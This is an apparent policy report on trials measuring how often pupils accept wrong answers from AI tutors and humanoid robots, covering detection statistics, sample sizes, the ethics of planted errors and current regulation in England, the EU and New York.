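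Researchers testing a safeguard should therefore look for a rise in d′, which would show that pupils have become better at telling the robot's errors from its correct statements. A criterion that moves towards zero may show only that pupils have become less willing to accept anything the robot says, including what is correct, which would make them harder to teach.

The Swedish figure for d′ is uncertain. Even if each of the 139 disagreements counts as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 1.0, so students may have been unable to tell the robot's right answers from its wrong ones. Their bias toward accepting its answers is fairly clear, because the interval for the criterion runs from about −1.2 to −0.7. Difficulty also inflates d′, because students accepted 37 of 39 corrections on the two hardest questions, where they had the least basis for judging the robot's answers.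 Without those questions, they accepted 46 of 55 right answers and d′ falls to 0.3.

Pooling answers from different students can distort d′ in the other direction. For example, two pupils might each have a d′ of 1, even though one accepts 98% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones while the other accepts 60% and 23%. Together they accept 79% and 54%, which gives a d′ of only 0.7. The Swedish students heard two wrong answers each, too few to calculate individual scores. Hearing 20 each over a term would be enough for rough scores.

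### How many pupils the trial needs

In Tanzania, Rutatola and colleagues found that about 24% of pupils gave up at least one right answer. Suppose that an on-screen tutor would have the same effect and that a robot raises the share to 34%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula then gives:

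*pupils per group ≈ 7.85 × (0.24 × 0.76 + 0.34 × 0.66) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 320*

The 7.85 comes from the two chosen percentages, and the 0.10 is the difference to be detected. With 27 pupils per group, as in Tanzania, researchers would have had only about a 13% chance of detecting it.

Other plans need more pupils.

| Plan | Pupils per group |
|---|---|
| Robot raises the share from 24% to 34% | 320 |
| The same, but 15% of pupils miss the later test | 380 |
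| The same, with a stricter threshold because the researchers compare the robot with three other machines | 430 |
| The same, but researchers assign whole classes of 25 | 700 |
| Robot raises the share only to 29% | 1,220 |

Assigning whole classes to the robot or to laptops makes it less likely that pupils using the robot will tell those using laptops that it makes things up. But pupils in a class share a teacher and influence one another, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 pupils from different schools. To compensate, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (class size − 1) × ICC, where the ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that lies between classes. Assuming an ICC of 5%, the multiplier is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, and each group would need about 29 classes. An ICC of 10% would raise that to 44.

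The starting figure of 24% also depends on how many chances pupils had to give way. The Tanzanian robot disputed four easy sums per pupil, and the share would be higher if it had made 20 errors. To keep the comparison fair, researchers should count the same number of errors for every pupil, such as the first four about familiar material.

Five groups of 320 would require 1,600 pupils, and reliable answers for each of three ages would require 4,800. A district choosing only between a robot and its on-screen version could run just those two groups, with 640 pupils.

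### The ethics of planted errors

Planting errors means telling children things the researchers know are false. Rutatola and colleagues had approval from the Tanzanian government and written consent from the teachers, who watched the sessions. They chose easy sums so that the pupils would recognise the robot's wrong answers, and they revealed the deception straight afterwards. They also informed parents about the study and gave them two weeks after the experiment to withdraw their child's data, but by then the child had already taken part. A commissioned trial should ask parents for consent beforehand and let any child refuse or stop.

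Some of these safeguards conflict with the aims of a longer trial. Errors in easy sums do little harm, but they cannot show what pupils absorb from errors about new material. Correcting every error at the end of a session, as in Tanzania, prevents researchers from testing later whether pupils still accept the errors, and it teaches pupils to expect tricks next time.

One compromise is to tell pupils and parents at the start that the tutor will make mistakes, some of them deliberate, and that everyone will get a full list at the end. This warning may make pupils accept fewer errors, but all five groups would hear it, so the comparison between them should still be valid unless the warning affects pupils with a robot differently. For new material, the researchers can choose facts outside the syllabus that nobody will act on, such as the year a minor canal opened. The Arduino question would be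 a bad choice for pupils who were about to build the circuit. If an ethics committee still finds the delay unacceptable, the researchers can correct each error immediately and use the later test to see whether the correction worked, which schools also need to know.

A trial with consent and corrections is easier to defend than a school buying an untested tutor. The school also exposes its pupils to errors, usually without knowing which statements were false or correcting them afterwards. In 2024, a UN advisory panel took the position that nobody should experiment on children with AI, which, taken literally, would rule out even a controlled trial. *Children are not test subjects*, by the children's rights organisation 5Rights, cites the panel's position in a complaint about companies that rush untested systems to market.

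### Recording the tutor's own errors

Researchers can avoid deceiving pupils by letting a live robot tutor make its own mistakes. Subject teachers would read the transcripts, mark the tutor's false statements without knowing which group a pupil was in, and look at what the pupil answered next.

Finding a tutor's errors takes a great deal of reading if the tutor is accurate. If it makes 200 checkable statements to each pupil in a month and 1% of them are wrong, 320 pupils would hear roughly 640 errors in total. Teachers would have to read all 64,000 statements to find every error. A random sample of 5,000 would contain about 50.

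Live errors also differ from group to group. An evaluator can therefore use them to measure how many false answers pupils still believe after using each product, which matters most to a buyer, but not whether the robot's body made those answers more believable. To combine the two approaches, an evaluator could collect a model's real mistakes in a small pilot, then plant them in all five groups. Every group would then hear the same realistic errors.

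These measurements require records of the tutoring sessions. Salamanca's district assured the public that Sally would not record audio or video or send data to Realbotix, according to ABC News' *New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike AI robot teacher* (2026). That protects pupils' privacy, but unless the system kept at least a written transcript, nobody could find its mistakes afterwards. The Tanzanian system shows one way to keep records and protect privacy. It saved pupils' answers and conversations but automatically anonymized them, and the only personal detail it passed to the language model was a first name.

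### What regulators ask for now

England has the most detailed standards for classroom products of this kind. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), addressed mainly to suppliers, covers several likely reasons why pupils accept errors. A product should not flatter pupils, mislead them or portray "absolute, or unjustified confidence". It should ask for a pupil's own attempt before explaining anything. It should also avoid names, characters and phrases such as "I think" that suggest a person, except in short role-play with a clear teaching purpose. Sally would probably fail to meet this last standard, as would the Tanzanian robot that introduced itself as Madam Mwajuma.

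Two of these expectations, that a robot should avoid unjustified confidence and that it should not sound like a person, can conflict when the robot talks. The Swedish robot expressed doubt by saying "I might be wrong", which is a natural way to avoid unjustified confidence but also makes the robot sound like a person. "This answer may be wrong" would meet both expectations.

Under the Department for Education's standards, suppliers should also log what pupils enter and what the product replies, test it with a realistic range of users, and tell teachers how often pupils get it to do their thinking for them. A school whose product met these standards would have a pupil's first attempt and the tutor's response, about half of what it needs to calculate an acceptance rate. But the department does not ask suppliers to check how many replies were true or to record whether pupils accepted the false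 ones. Because it also tells suppliers not to deceive users, a trial with planted errors would probably need an explicit exception.

The European Union's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Limante (2026) quotes the four uses in education that qualify: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. A tutor's classification therefore depends on what the school does with its output. In May, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to help suppliers and authorities with such cases. In the examples in the Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its reports to help set grades, but a pronunciation tool that only gives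 pupils feedback is not.

By that reasoning, the high-risk duties would not apply to a robot that explains circuits but plays no part in grading, even if it taught many false things. The law's wording leaves some doubt, because evaluating learning outcomes includes using them "to steer the learning process", and a tutor that chooses the next exercise based on a pupil's last answer does something close to that.

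The Act would not require suppliers to report an error acceptance rate, even for a high-risk tutor. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must enable the people who oversee a system to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In a school, that person would normally be a teacher, so the duty does not cover the pupil who believes a wrong answer. It also requires only awareness, which a supplier might try to provide with a paragraph in the manual. The Act's separate requirement for appropriate accuracy applies to the system's output, not to whether people accept it.

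A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, finds that the law does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. This gap includes a robot's face, which is part of its design, and its role as a tutor, which is part of its context. Lawmakers have also postponed the Act's existing duties on over-reliance until December 2, 2027 for uses in education, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

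UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, which reached its third version in 2025, sets out ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, transparency and preparing children for developments in AI. These requirements are broad, so a government that adopted them would still have to decide what to measure. In UNICEF's *Children’s perspectives on their best interests and AI*, some children worried that AI systems make mistakes and that this could affect their learning.

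The New York state education department's concerns about Salamanca included "instructional" ones, which could cover false answers, though the department did not mention these specifically. In July 2026 the department was also preparing statewide guidance on AI in schools, as Gould reported, and New York City had paused all purchases of educational software until it revised its own policy. The bill in the state senate singles out humanoid robots, which makes most sense if the robot's body adds to the risk. The department could test whether it does by requiring any district that pilots a robot to report how many right and wrong answers pupils accept from the robot and from the same tutor on a laptop.
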